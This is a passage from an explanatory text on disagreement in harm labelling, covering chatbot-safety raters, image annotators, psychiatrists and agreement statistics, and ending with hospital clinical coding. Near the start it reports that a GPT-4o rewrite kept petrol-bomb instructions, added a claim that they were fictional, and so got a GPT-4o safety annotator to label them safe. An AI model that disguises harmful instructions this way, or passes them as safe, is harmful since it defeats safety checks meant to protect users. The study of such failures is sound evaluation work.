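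In a further test, GPT-4o rewrote unsafe texts to remove the concepts identified by the rules. The annotator, also GPT-4o, changed its label as the rules predicted in most cases, but some of the rewrites were poor tests. One left instructions for a petrol bomb intact and added a note calling them fictional, after which the annotator labelled them safe.

### What the DICES raters were judging

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to people, using DICES, a set of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. Each of 123 raters labelled whether the chatbot's final reply was safe in all 350 conversations. According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), which introduced the data, one safety expert also gave each conversation a gold label and five others verified it. For this analysis the researchers wrote a new list of 54 concepts, some describing behaviour,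 such as "model: changing the subject".

Some raters had rules that marked a conversation as unsafe when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot answered safely. They seem to have judged the whole exchange instead of the reply. Oesterling and colleagues call this an operational failure. The task's design may have contributed, because raters also had to evaluate the legibility of the entire conversation.

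Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject after a user said something offensive. The gold label was "safe", but these raters thought the chatbot should have refused or corrected the user. A third group objected to follow-up questions, which were also labeled "safe" but can invite a user to keep talking about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attributed both disputes to the policy, which was unclear about whether deflecting or asking a question is good enough.

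In all three patterns the rater was stricter than the expert. The method made this inevitable, because it covered only rules that raters had and the gold labels lacked, and every rule is a reason to call something unsafe. But when the two disagreed, the experts were usually stricter. The gold label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe" in 30 percent of the conversations, while the reverse was true in 4 percent. Looking for rules that the experts had and the raters lacked might explain more of the disagreement.

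The human results also have weaker support than the tests on AI annotators. Each rater supplied only 350 labels from which to infer a set of rules. The dataset's compilers flagged 19 of the 123 raters as unreliable, and the 43,050 ratings that Oesterling and colleagues report include those raters' labels, which matters because a rule fitted to careless labels can be mistaken for a policy the rater was following.

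Most annotation projects collect too few labels per item to repeat even this much. AIhub's *NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024) reports that with all 123 raters, about 20 percent of the conversations split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe". With 20 to 50 raters the proportion was 23 to 35 percent, and with fewer than 20 it was around 40 percent or more. Projects typically use three to five raters per item, so they cannot easily tell whether a conversation divides people in general or just happened to split those few raters.

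Oesterling and colleagues also fitted models to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

A second example is less convincing. College-educated raters objected when the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, and raters with no more than a high school education did not. The rule that picked out this case combined false claims, coordinated misinformation, a user considering some action and a chatbot refusing to comply, which doesn't describe advice about tea well. A rule can predict where two groups will disagree without describing what they disagree about. The researchers also warn against concluding from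 their results that demographic identity causes the differences.

### Reviewers who dispute the categories

In DICES, researchers had to infer the raters' reasoning, but annotators of generated images have explained theirs in writing. For *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people of varied ethnicity, gender and age. Each rated about 50 of 1,000 images, all generated from prompts that people had written to get harmful pictures from AI systems. The annotators scored how harmful each image was to themselves and to others, chose reasons such as violence, sexual content or stereotyping, and could add a comment. They left 5,372 comments, though a third of the annotators wrote none and 90 wrote more than 20 each.

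Annotators had instructions to concentrate on the image, but many also judged the prompt. "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is. Yikes," one wrote. Like the DICES raters, they saw two things and had to label one.

Many annotators also treated technical flaws as harm. One read a distorted face as "indicative of pain", while another excused a different image because the man "just has a bit of a distorted face". The task gave no instructions about image quality. An image made from a prompt about red paint over a sleeping man received 28 votes for "violent" and 4 for "not harmful". Some annotators saw blood, and others pointed out that it was described as paint.

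Annotators also split between categories that could fit the same image. For a picture of a secretary sitting on a table, they chose "sexual" 19 times and "stereotype" 18 times. Wang and colleagues noticed that nudity tended to distract annotators from other concerns, perhaps because it is easier to recognise than a stereotype.

The word "harmful" also does not specify who might be harmed. On a scale from 0 to 4, White annotators gave an average of 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others. Black annotators gave 1.09 and 1.23, a much smaller gap. Women's two scores were also closer together than men's. This pattern hardly changed when the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, so it was not just a reaction to pictures of women. The annotators may have been imagining different "others", or the same people with different sensitivities. The researchers could not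 determine which, because they had only the comments and could not ask follow-up questions.

One could reasonably expect trained professionals to agree more closely. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had a detailed scoring guide and a 90-minute practice session with group discussion. Each then rated 360 replies, 90 from each of four AI models, on eight factors such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. The user messages were all invented.

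The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. Values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor, and the values for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed modestly more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). On a five-point scale, their scores differed from their shared average by about 0.60 of a point for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD.

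The reviewers agreed least on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which concerns how clearly a reply conveys a chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2. Expert A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4.

Interviews showed why the experts' scores differed. Expert C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both applied a recognisable standard, and an average of their scores would represent neither expert's judgement.

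The psychiatrists did not always treat the builders' eight factors as separate either. Their scores for the severity and likelihood of harm were highly correlated (0.91), which suggests that they formed one overall impression of risk and used it for both. They also differed in which factors they separated. Empathy and boundaries were closely correlated in Expert B's scores (0.90) but almost uncorrelated in Expert C's (0.05).

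The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each rated every reply once, so we don't know whether they would give the same reply the same score again. Random inconsistency could account for some of the low agreement, but it could hardly explain why C gave the same score 332 times.

### Where the causes run together

Jafari and colleagues consider the dispute over boundaries a conflict of values, and they doubt that more group discussion would have resolved it. The dispute could be mistaken for ambiguity in the scoring guide, because Expert A could easily have followed a rule such as "the reply must state that it comes from an AI", and the scores would then have converged. But that rule is Expert C's position, so adding it would have meant taking a side.

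Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing a policy that asks for outputs to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The phrase is vague, and anyone who makes it precise has to decide whose idea of freedom or equality counts. The DICES policy was also unclear about deflection, and clarifying it would require a value judgment about whether a chatbot should challenge a bigot or steer the conversation elsewhere.

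Missing information can also contribute to a conflict of values. Expert C wanted explicit disclaimers partly because a chatbot cannot know how isolated users are or whom they might consult. C might have accepted a looser standard if more were known about the user. The disagreement therefore comes partly from impossibility, as well as from ambiguity and values.

Even judging the wrong target is not always a simple mistake. A DICES rater who marks a conversation unsafe because of what the user said may have misread the instructions, or may believe that any friendly reply to such a user is harmful. Both could produce the same pattern in the labels. Oesterling and colleagues say their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why, so finding the reason would require asking the raters.

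Whether a disagreement counts as subjectivity or identity depends on whose judgement the builder wants. Wang and colleagues describe an image from a prompt containing a racial slur against Black people. Every Black annotator labelled it safe and every other annotator labelled it unsafe. This is a difference in values if the builder wants a cross-section of the public, but if the builder wants the judgement of the people the slur targets, most of the annotators were the wrong people to ask.

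The example also counts against one of Oesterling and colleagues' proposals, which is to add the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that a text is unsafe if it breaks any group's rules. This would protect minorities who see a harm that others miss, but it could not help a minority that finds something acceptable when the majority does not.

The categories are still useful as a series of checks, starting with the easiest. A manager can find out whether the same reviewer gives the same label again, whether the screen showed enough to decide, and whether the written rule covers the case. If all three checks pass and reviewers still disagree, more training will not resolve the disagreement, and someone with authority over the policy has to choose between their readings.

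Writing the choice into the rules can leave the disagreement in place and change only how it is classified. Suppose the platform in the case of Councillor Dale adds a line stating that harassment includes abuse of elected officials. The rule is no longer ambiguous, so a reviewer who believes that citizens may insult their politicians and keeps clearing such posts is now making errors by Harvey and colleagues' definition, much as Cisco's annotators did when they passed over film piracy that the rules listed as a crime. An audit would lead to retraining on a rule the reviewer already understands.

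## Measuring agreement between builders and reviewers

An organisation can test whether a classifier builder and a frontline reviewer use a label the same way by having both label the same items and comparing the results. The usual summary is a measure of inter-annotator agreement, a number that is higher when the two sets of labels match more closely. Statisticians have invented dozens of these measures, and the five in common use can give results as far apart as 0.59 and 0.94 on the same labels.

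### One table, five measures

Suppose a policy writer and a reviewer at the vendor judge the same 1,000 posts for harassment, and neither sees the other's answers.

| | Reviewer: harassment | Reviewer: not harassment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder: harassment | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Builder: not harassment | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two labels match, here (50 + 890) / 1,000, or 94 percent. A moderator's audit score is one example. People can agree by luck, especially when nearly every item gets the same label. If the builder marked 10 percent of the posts at random and the reviewer marked 6 percent at random, without reading any of them, they would both mark the same 0.6 percent and both pass the same 84.6 percent, for a total agreement of 85.2 percent.

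Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *Pₒ* for the observed agreement and *Pₑ* for the agreement expected by chance,

*κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.940 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) = 0.59*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters who each choose one category per item. It estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category, so it suits comparing builders with reviewers, who may use a label at different rates.

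Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters per item. It counts the pairs of raters who agree. If *nⱼ* of an item's *n* raters chose category *j*, the item's agreement is

*Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)*

When two of three reviewers choose "harassment" and one does not, one pair in three agrees and the item scores 1/3. *Pₒ* is the average score over all items. Fleiss' kappa calculates *Pₑ* as *Σ pⱼ²*, where *pⱼ* is category *j*'s share of all labels, pooled across raters. This treats the raters as interchangeable, which is reasonable for a crowd of annotators but less so for builders and reviewers.

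Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

*α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ*

*Dₒ* is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and *Dₑ* is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha can be calculated even when some labels are missing, and the analyst decides how much each disagreement counts. With severity grades, "severe" against "none" can count for more than "severe" against "moderate". When items carry several labels, partly overlapping sets of labels can count as partial agreement.

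AC1, from the statistician Kilem Gwet, keeps kappa's main formula but calculates chance differently. For *K* categories,

*Pₑ = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (K − 1)*

With two categories, the chance agreement used in AC1 is *2p(1 − p)*, where *p* is the share of positive labels, so it is at most 0.5. Analysts often choose AC1 when one category dominates the data.

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) explains which agreement measures suit which kinds of data. The table below combines this advice with the results for the 1,000 posts.

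| Measure | Agreement expected by chance | Result | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Ignored | 0.940 | A quick check by two raters |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.852 | 0.595 | Two raters, one category per item |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.853 | 0.592 | Several interchangeable raters, the same number for every item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.853 | 0.593 | Any number of raters, missing labels, severity grades |
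| Gwet's AC1 | 0.147 | 0.930 | Two or more raters, one category very common |

### Why the figures differ when harm is rare

Kappa and AC1 use the same observed agreement of 0.94, so they differ only because of their chance terms. With two categories, AC1's chance term is one minus that of Fleiss' kappa. If harm is rare, kappa's term is therefore close to 1 and AC1's is close to 0. Kappa leaves only about 15 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, and the 60 disputed posts account for 6 of them.

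The gap between kappa and AC1 disappears when harm is common. Suppose the builder and the reviewer still disagreed on 60 posts, split 50 and 10, but agreed that 470 posts were harassment and 470 were not. They would still agree on 94 percent of posts, and kappa and AC1 would both be 0.88.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect within a single project. The project used a language model to find and sort Reddit posts about harms from AI, and two researchers checked the model's work at each stage. They agreed 90 percent of the time on whether a post described an AI harm, with a kappa of 0.78 and an AC1 of 0.82. They agreed 92 percent of the time on whether the model's summaries were factual, but kappa was only 0.29 while AC1 was 0.91. Half the posts for the harm question came from those the model had flagged and half from the rest, so both answers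 were common. Nearly all the summaries were factual, which left little room for agreement to exceed chance. A prison study discussed in the next section found a larger gap, with 92.9 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.12.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some regard it as a reason to abandon kappa. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. One question was whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. The reported agreement on this question was 84.2 percent, but kappa was 0.042, while AC1 was 0.881. Zec and colleagues concluded that AC1 might always be appropriate to use.

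Their own counts suggest a different conclusion. One evaluator chose "community" four times, another six times and the third never. All three gave the same answer on 48 trials, or 84.2 percent, and that answer must have been "individual" because the third evaluator never chose "community". The other nine trials received ten "community" labels in total, so only one trial can have received that label from two people. The evaluators almost never agreed on which trials were the unusual "community" ones, so a kappa near zero is a fair summary if the purpose was to find those trials.

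AC1 has the opposite weakness. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that it can be positive even when annotators label independently at random, if they both favour the same answer. In the harassment example, random marking at the builder's and reviewer's actual rates would give an AC1 of about 0.83. A reviewer who cleared every post without reading it would agree with the builder 90 percent of the time, giving an AC1 of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.

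The dispute is partly about what counts as chance agreement. Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every label as a guess. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts this objection with a reply from Kraemer and colleagues, who say that it is hard for any measure to be reliable in a very homogeneous population. On this view, a low kappa reflects a real difficulty, because raters who see almost nothing but harmless posts have few opportunities to show that they can tell harmful posts from harmless ones.

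Simulations have not settled which agreement coefficient to use. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared coefficients on a million two-by-two tables and preferred AC1 to kappa. But it judged them against a coefficient called G, which in such tables depends only on percent agreement, so coefficients that stay close to percent agreement were bound to do well.

For a rare harm it is more informative to separate agreement about its presence from agreement about its absence. Positive agreement is twice the number of items that both people marked, divided by the total number of marks they made:

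*positive agreement = (2 × 50) / (100 + 60) = 62.5 percent*

The same calculation for the unmarked posts gives a negative agreement of 96.7 percent. Adding 9,000 birthday greetings that both people left unmarked would raise percent agreement to 99.4 and AC1 to 0.99. Positive agreement would still be 62.5 percent, because the greetings contain no information about how either person understands harassment. Kappa would rise only from 0.59 to 0.62.

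Long lists of categories inflate agreement in a similar way. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators checked a news sentence for 31 types of bias. One chose political bias and projection bias. The other two chose neither, but both chose unsubstantiated claims and word choice. Agreement across all 31 yes-or-no decisions was still 89 percent, because all three annotators left 26 of the types blank. Menzner and Leidner acknowledge that blank boxes can be informative, as when an engineer inspects an aircraft and ticks no defects. But a blank box is informative only if the annotator considered it.

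Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting how common each label is alongside it. Otherwise, a team can calculate all five figures and publish the most flattering one.

### Which way the disagreement runs

None of the five measures shows whether the builder or the reviewer marks more posts. The builder marked 50 posts that the reviewer cleared, and the reviewer marked 10 that the builder cleared. The table below compares this split with two others. In all three, the builder and reviewer marked 50 of the same posts and disagreed on 60 others.

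| Builder only | Reviewer only | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 94 | 0.595 | 0.930 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 94 | 0.595 | 0.930 | 26.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 94 | 0.592 | 0.930 | 0 |

A reviewer who reads harassment too narrowly, one who reads it too broadly and one who leans neither way all get the same percent agreement and AC1. Cohen's kappa is very slightly lower for the reviewer who leans neither way, because two people who label at different rates would agree less often by chance. Geijer and colleagues note more generally that alpha and the kappas do not distinguish systematic bias from random variation.

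McNemar's test does look for a lean. It ignores the posts on which the two people agreed. If the builder and the reviewer used the label equally often, the disputed posts should split about evenly, 30 and 30. With *b* for the builder-only posts and *c* for the reviewer-only posts, the statistic is

*(b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 10)² / 60 = 26.7*

An even split in the long run would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, and a value as high as 26.7 less than once in a million. The statistic is the same in both directions, so the counts are needed to tell who marked more posts. The builder marked 10 percent of the posts and the reviewer 6 percent, a difference of 4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 1.5. The reviewer is applying the label more narrowly, and let through half of the posts the builder considered harassment.

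Random slips can also produce a lopsided split, but here they would skew it in the opposite direction. A reviewer who hit the wrong key on 4 percent of all posts would wrongly mark about 36 of the 900 harmless posts as harmful and wrongly clear about 4 of the 100 harmful ones. Inattention is a more serious alternative explanation, since a reviewer who skims will miss offending sentences and clear too many posts. McNemar's test cannot distinguish inattention from a narrow definition. Reading the 50 posts might reveal which it is if most are the same kind of case, such as insults to politicians.

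The test also assumes one builder label and one reviewer label per post. If all the reviewer labels come from one person, the result may describe only that person. In a very large sample, even a trivial difference in rates will be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters as well as its significance.

Severity grades need a different measure, because a nurse and a policy writer can agree that harm occurred but grade its severity differently. Geijer and colleagues describe the Svensson method, which compares ordered grades from two raters. Its measure of relative position, which ranges from −1 to 1, shows whether one rater systematically grades higher than the other. A separate figure measures the remaining individual variation. A hospital could use both figures to distinguish a ward that grades every fall one step too low from a ward that grades falls erratically.

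### Agreement inside a team

High agreement among reviewers can hide a shared misreading. In the earlier example, two review teams each disagreed with the policy team on 4 percent of 10,000 posts, one through random slips and the other by exempting 400 insults to politicians. The kappas below assume that another 400 posts contain harassment everyone recognises, that the policy team is perfectly consistent, that two members of each team label all the posts, and that one member's slips are independent of the other's.

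| | Within the review team | Between reviewers and policy team |
|---|---|---|
| Team with random slips | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Team with a shared misreading | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Measuring only internal agreement makes the team that misreads the policy look flawless and suggests retraining the team that understands it. Comparing each team's labels with the policy team's reverses the order. Agreement between groups that is well below the agreement within each group indicates a mismatch, because people are agreeing with their own colleagues more than with the other group.

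Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, developed a measure for this comparison. Their cross-kappa works like Cohen's kappa, but every pair of labels takes one label from each group:

*κₓ = 1 − Dₒ(X, Y) / Dₑ(X, Y)*

*Dₒ(X, Y)* is the average disagreement when a member of group *X* and a member of group *Y* label the same item, and *Dₑ(X, Y)* is the average disagreement when the two labels come from randomly chosen items. If each group gives one label per item, cross-kappa equals Cohen's kappa.

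A low cross-kappa can mean that the groups differ or merely that both are inconsistent. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the groups' internal agreement:

*normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(κ within X × κ within Y)*

A result near 1 means the groups differ no more than you would expect from the inconsistency within each group. The result is 0.98 for the review team with random slips and 0.65 for the team with the misreading.

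Wong and colleagues tested the measure on about four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the same videos using the same form. For some emotions, raters in different cities agreed nearly as much as raters in the same city. On sadness, raters in Mexico City and Budapest had internal kappas of 0.51 and 0.52 and a cross-kappa of 0.47.

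For contentment, internal agreement was 0.45 in Mexico City and 0.64 in Kuala Lumpur, which many researchers would accept, but the cross-kappa between the two cities was −0.03. Raters in each city had a fairly consistent idea of what contentment looks like, but they agreed with raters in the other city no more often than chance. Mexico City and Budapest had a cross-kappa of 0.27 on the same emotion, so Kuala Lumpur was the one that differed, though that does not make its raters wrong.

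The ratings for awe show why the normalisation is needed. The cross-kappa between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but agreement within each city was also low, at 0.12. The normalised figure was 0.69, so most of the apparent gap between the cities came from disagreement among raters within each city.

The raters were crowdworkers judging faces, and none of them had written the categories. The study is evidence that agreement within one group can fail to carry over to another, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with harm labels. Wong and colleagues also say that cross-kappa still needs confidence intervals, as well as further study where one category is very common, as is usual in moderation. Like other kinds of kappa, it doesn't show which group applies a label more often, so an analyst still has to compare the two groups' rates.

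### A comparison that can find a mismatch

In a better test, builders and reviewers label the same items independently, with at least two people from each group labeling every item. The second person makes it possible to measure agreement within each group. If the builders agree with one another only half the time, the reviewers have no single definition to match.

In blind labelling, nobody sees the other group's labels or the classifier's output. Everyone should also see the same information, or a difference in their labels may come from what they were shown rather than how they define harm. Discussion should wait until all the labels are in. Geijer and colleagues warn that when raters agree on a joint score, the more experienced rater may sway the less experienced one. A vendor's reviewer discussing labels with the person who wrote the policy is in a similar position to the less experienced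 rater.

The sample needs enough harmful items to be informative. If harassment makes up 1 percent of posts, a random 1,000 contains about ten examples. Organisations can include extra items that the classifier flagged, as Cisco did with its sample of ChatGPT conversations. They can also include some that it passed, since builders and reviewers may find harms it missed. Kappa depends on how common harm is, so the score from an enriched sample is a poor guide to the score on ordinary traffic unless the analyst weights the results to match. The comparison between the two groups is still fair because both labelled the same items.

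Each category then needs its own result. Menzner and Leidner show that when analysts combine several labels into one overall score of the Fleiss type, each label's weight is *2p(1 − p)*, where *p* is the share of items it applies to. A category that applies to half the items gets about 25 times the weight of one that applies to 1 percent. A platform could therefore have a good overall score despite a serious mismatch on a rare category such as threats of violence. AC1 does the opposite and gives the rare category about twice the weight of the common one. Analysts can avoid the problem by giving each category a separate row with both groups' rates, positive agreement, and kappas within and between groups.

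The last step is to read the disputed items and sort them by cause, using the five sources of disagreement that Harvey and colleagues distinguish. Suppose 38 of the 50 posts that only the builder marked are insults to elected officials, and the other 12 have nothing in common. The 38 point to a gap or a dispute in the policy, which reminding people to concentrate would not fix. The 12 may be slips, which the team can check by requeuing them some weeks later. It helps to have one person from each group do the sorting, because a policy writer working alone is likely to classify a different reading of the policy as an error.

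Comparing labels with gold labels takes fewer resources, but it measures agreement only partly. Wong and colleagues object that accuracy against gold labels doesn't account for chance agreement and assumes a correct answer exists. If the gold labels are inconsistent, even an ideal reviewer cannot reach 100 percent accuracy. Gold labels with one answer per item also don't show whether the experts who chose them agreed.

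### How the list of categories affects the score

Agreement depends on the options raters are given as well as on the raters themselves. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, studied the programme in which volunteers on X add explanatory notes to misleading posts. To sort the notes by topic, they had a language model propose 118 topics from a sample, then merged these into 60. Four annotators then labelled 201 notes each, with three people labelling every note.

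Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.338. All three annotators chose the same topic for 17.9 percent of the notes. The researchers then merged related categories, for instance folding "vaccine and drug misinformation" into a general health category, leaving 42 categories. After the merge, kappa rose to 0.431 and three-way agreement to 28.7 percent. The annotators' majority label also matched the language model's label more often, on 45.9 percent of notes, up from 36.2 percent.

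The study does not report whether the annotators labelled the notes again or the researchers converted the old labels to the new list. If the researchers only converted the labels, three-way agreement could not have fallen, because labels that matched before categories were merged still match, and some that differed now match too. A rise in kappa is slightly stronger evidence that annotators understood the categories better, since broader categories also raise the agreement expected by chance. But both agreement and kappa could rise without any annotator understanding a category better.

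Merging categories also discards distinctions that somebody may need. When Mohammadi and colleagues cut the original 118 topics to 60, they put "hate speech misinformation" into a category called "human rights and social justice". That may be harmless in a study of topics. If a platform merged hate speech with harassment, agreement would improve on posts that some reviewers label hate speech and others label harassment, but the platform could no longer see that disagreement. The merger also wouldn't change how reviewers label a post insulting a politician if they think such insults aren't a violation.

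Rowe and colleagues measured agreement on actual harm categories. Their taxonomy has 12 broad types of AI harm and 47 narrower ones, including deepfake abuse, wrongful account bans and grief at losing an AI companion. A language model labeled posts with these types, often giving a post more than one label. Two researchers then reviewed 60 posts with a total of 129 labels and judged whether all, some or none of each post's labels were right. They agreed on 43 of the 60 posts (71.7 percent), with an AC1 of 0.645 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.309.

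Rowe and colleagues attribute the modest scores to vague posts and overlapping harms. Part of the gap between the two coefficients arises because most of the model's labels were acceptable, so favourable verdicts were common. Kappa rose to 0.37 or 0.47, depending on the weighting, when the researchers gave partial credit for near misses such as "all" versus "some".

The researchers approved or rejected labels they could already see, which is easier than choosing from 59 possibilities. Two people may both accept "financial fraud" for a post that one of them would have called a deepfake without seeing that label, so agreement could have been lower if they had chosen labels independently. The researchers were also checking a model's labels, so the result does not show how frontline reviewers would read the same list.

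In the same project, the two researchers checked 14 labels for who was affected by a harm. They agreed on 12 of them (85.7 percent), but kappa was exactly 0. Rowe and colleagues explain that kappa falls to zero when one annotator gives the same verdict every time. One researcher had evidently accepted all 14 labels, while the other rejected two. Fourteen labels are too few to draw much of a conclusion from either the kappa of 0 or the AC1 of 0.835.

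### Cut-offs for "good" agreement

Researchers often interpret kappa with a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On this scale, agreement is fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Many journals expect a kappa of at least 0.6. Mohammadi and colleagues use the scale to report that agreement rose from fair to moderate when the number of categories fell from 60 to 42.

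Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions in their scale were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended it as a guide. The scale was designed for kappa, and Geijer and colleagues consider it inappropriate for AC1, which tends to be higher than kappa when one category dominates. On this scale, the researchers' agreement on the same 60 posts in Rowe and colleagues' study would be fair by kappa and substantial by AC1.

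Even among kappas, a single cut-off doesn't represent the same level of agreement in every study, because kappa depends on how common the harm is, how many categories there are and how hard the items are to judge. Geijer and colleagues therefore advise against comparing kappas from different studies except in broad terms. Wong and colleagues found that when different raters used the same form on the same videos, the kappa for "contemplation" was 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur.

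Wong and colleagues also argue that 0.6 is unrealistic for subjective work by varied groups. They cite kappas of 0.2 to 0.4 for judgements of toxic comments. They think the rigid standard has backfired, because the makers of some widely used datasets stopped reporting agreement. The researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed often aimed for high agreement even when they doubted that it was the best sign of quality, because peer reviewers expected it. A team under that pressure can reach a high score by dropping difficult items or merging categories.

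A strict standard is still partly justified, because low agreement can mean that labels are too noisy to use, and a team that can blame any low score on the subjectivity of the task has no reason to fix bad instructions. Wong and colleagues propose a relative standard instead. Trusted annotators label a sample of the same items, and the team checks whether the crowd agrees with them about as well as those annotators agree with one another. This works only if the organisation has decided whose reading to trust.

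How much agreement is enough also depends on how the organisation will use the labels. The builder and reviewer in the harassment example had a kappa of 0.59, just below the usual cut-off. That might be enough for a platform that only wanted to know whether harassment was rising from month to month, provided its reviewers kept interpreting harassment the same way. But if the platform trained a classifier on the reviewer's decisions, the training data would include 50 posts that the policy forbids, labelled as acceptable, and a kappa just above the cut-off, at 0.61, would hardly make that safer.

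## Clinical coding and harm grading in hospitals

Hospitals label harm in two main ways. After a patient goes home, clinical coders assign codes, some of which stand for injuries that the care caused. Nurses and doctors also report incidents such as falls and drug errors, and grade how badly each one hurt the patient. Researchers have compared both kinds of label with how other people judged the same cases, sometimes across thousands of records.

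### From a chart to a code

Coders use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's list of diseases, injuries and their causes. For *Barriers to data quality resulting from the process of coding health information* (2017), Lucyk, Tang and Quan interviewed 28 coders in Alberta, Canada, about their work.

Doctors and nurses write notes for one another during a hospital stay, and clerks later gather the notes, test results and discharge summary into a chart. A coder reads the chart, assigns codes and picks one condition as the "most responsible diagnosis", the one that best accounts for the stay. Another condition counts as significant only if it needed more than maintenance treatment, lengthened the stay by at least 24 hours or significantly affected the treatment. The codes go into a database that officials and researchers use to track disease and judge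 the quality of care. In some health systems, the codes also affect payment. In Australia, for example, hospitals assign each admission to a diagnosis-related group, and many insurers pay according to the group.

Clinical coders work from a clinician's description without examining the patient, whereas content moderators look at the post itself. Meaning can therefore change when coders interpret the clinician's words and again when they fit those words to the classification.

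Coders are not allowed to make diagnoses. A doctor might record a patient's kidney filtration rate, a number that indicates the stage of chronic kidney disease. Unless the doctor also names the stage, the coder must enter "chronic kidney disease, unspecified", even if she can work out the stage herself. One coder described telling doctors, "you call it this, but we need to hear these words". If only a nurse documented a coexisting condition, the coder enters it as a secondary diagnosis that does not count as significant.

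The rule stops people who have never met the patient from guessing at diagnoses, and it makes coding more reliable. But it can also make the codes less valid. Two coders who follow it will both write "unspecified", and the stage will be missing from both records.

A coder who is unsure what a doctor meant can send the doctor a question, called a clinician query. Canada's national coding standards suggest returning unclear charts to the doctor, but Lucyk and colleagues found that urban hospitals strongly discouraged this. Coders had a quota of about 25 charts a day and a monthly deadline that did not apply to doctors. Some doctors took up to a year to write a discharge summary, and one coder estimated that as many as 80 percent of charts arrived without one. When the summary was missing, coders worked from earlier notes, although the diagnosis might have changed by the time the patient left.

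Coders' habits differed where the rules allowed a choice. An interviewee who had worked in both Calgary and Edmonton said that coders in Calgary recorded intravenous antibiotics and coders in Edmonton did not. Another interviewee always coded a history of smoking, which was optional, "just because I'm an avid non-smoker".

Canadian coding is fairly accurate by one measure. When the national health information institute re-examined charts from 2009–2010, 84.4 percent of the significant diagnoses in the database also appeared in the charts. That figure does not cover conditions that coders missed.

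### Urosepsis at two sites

Some Alberta doctors wrote "urosepsis" in their notes, and the coders' software gave it the same code as "urinary tract infection." A urinary tract infection can be minor, but a coding coordinator then learned from doctors that they used "urosepsis" to mean a urinary infection with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Two sites responded with opposite instructions. One told its coders to enter sepsis as the most responsible diagnosis, so that the record would reflect the longer stay and greater resources sepsis requires. The coordinator at the other site told coders to enter a urinary tract infection, because "If you meant sepsis, you better say sepsis".

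Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 patients for urinary infections with sepsis, and the doctors write "urosepsis" every time. If one hospital codes this as sepsis and the other as a urinary infection, the database will show 100 cases of sepsis at the first and none at the second. Canadian hospitals give each type of case a resource intensity weight, an estimate of how much care it uses. If the weight were 2 for sepsis and 1 for a urinary infection (invented figures), the first hospital would get credit for 200 units of care and the second for 100, although they did the same work. The second hospital would also seem to keep patients too long for a minor illness and to have an unusually high death rate among them.

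Each instruction has a justification. Coding "urosepsis" as sepsis follows what the doctors said they meant, and coding it as an infection follows the principle that coders do not infer diagnoses. If some doctors use the word loosely for an ordinary infection, coding it as sepsis will exaggerate how ill those patients were. An audit within either site would find the coders in perfect agreement. Asking each doctor what they meant would settle individual cases, and a single rule for the province would at least make the sites comparable.

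Lucyk and colleagues do not report how many records the instructions affected or whether any hospital's funding changed. Their interviews show that the sites coded the same word differently, but the effects on statistics and resources follow from how hospitals use the codes.

### Pressure injuries and the cost of asking

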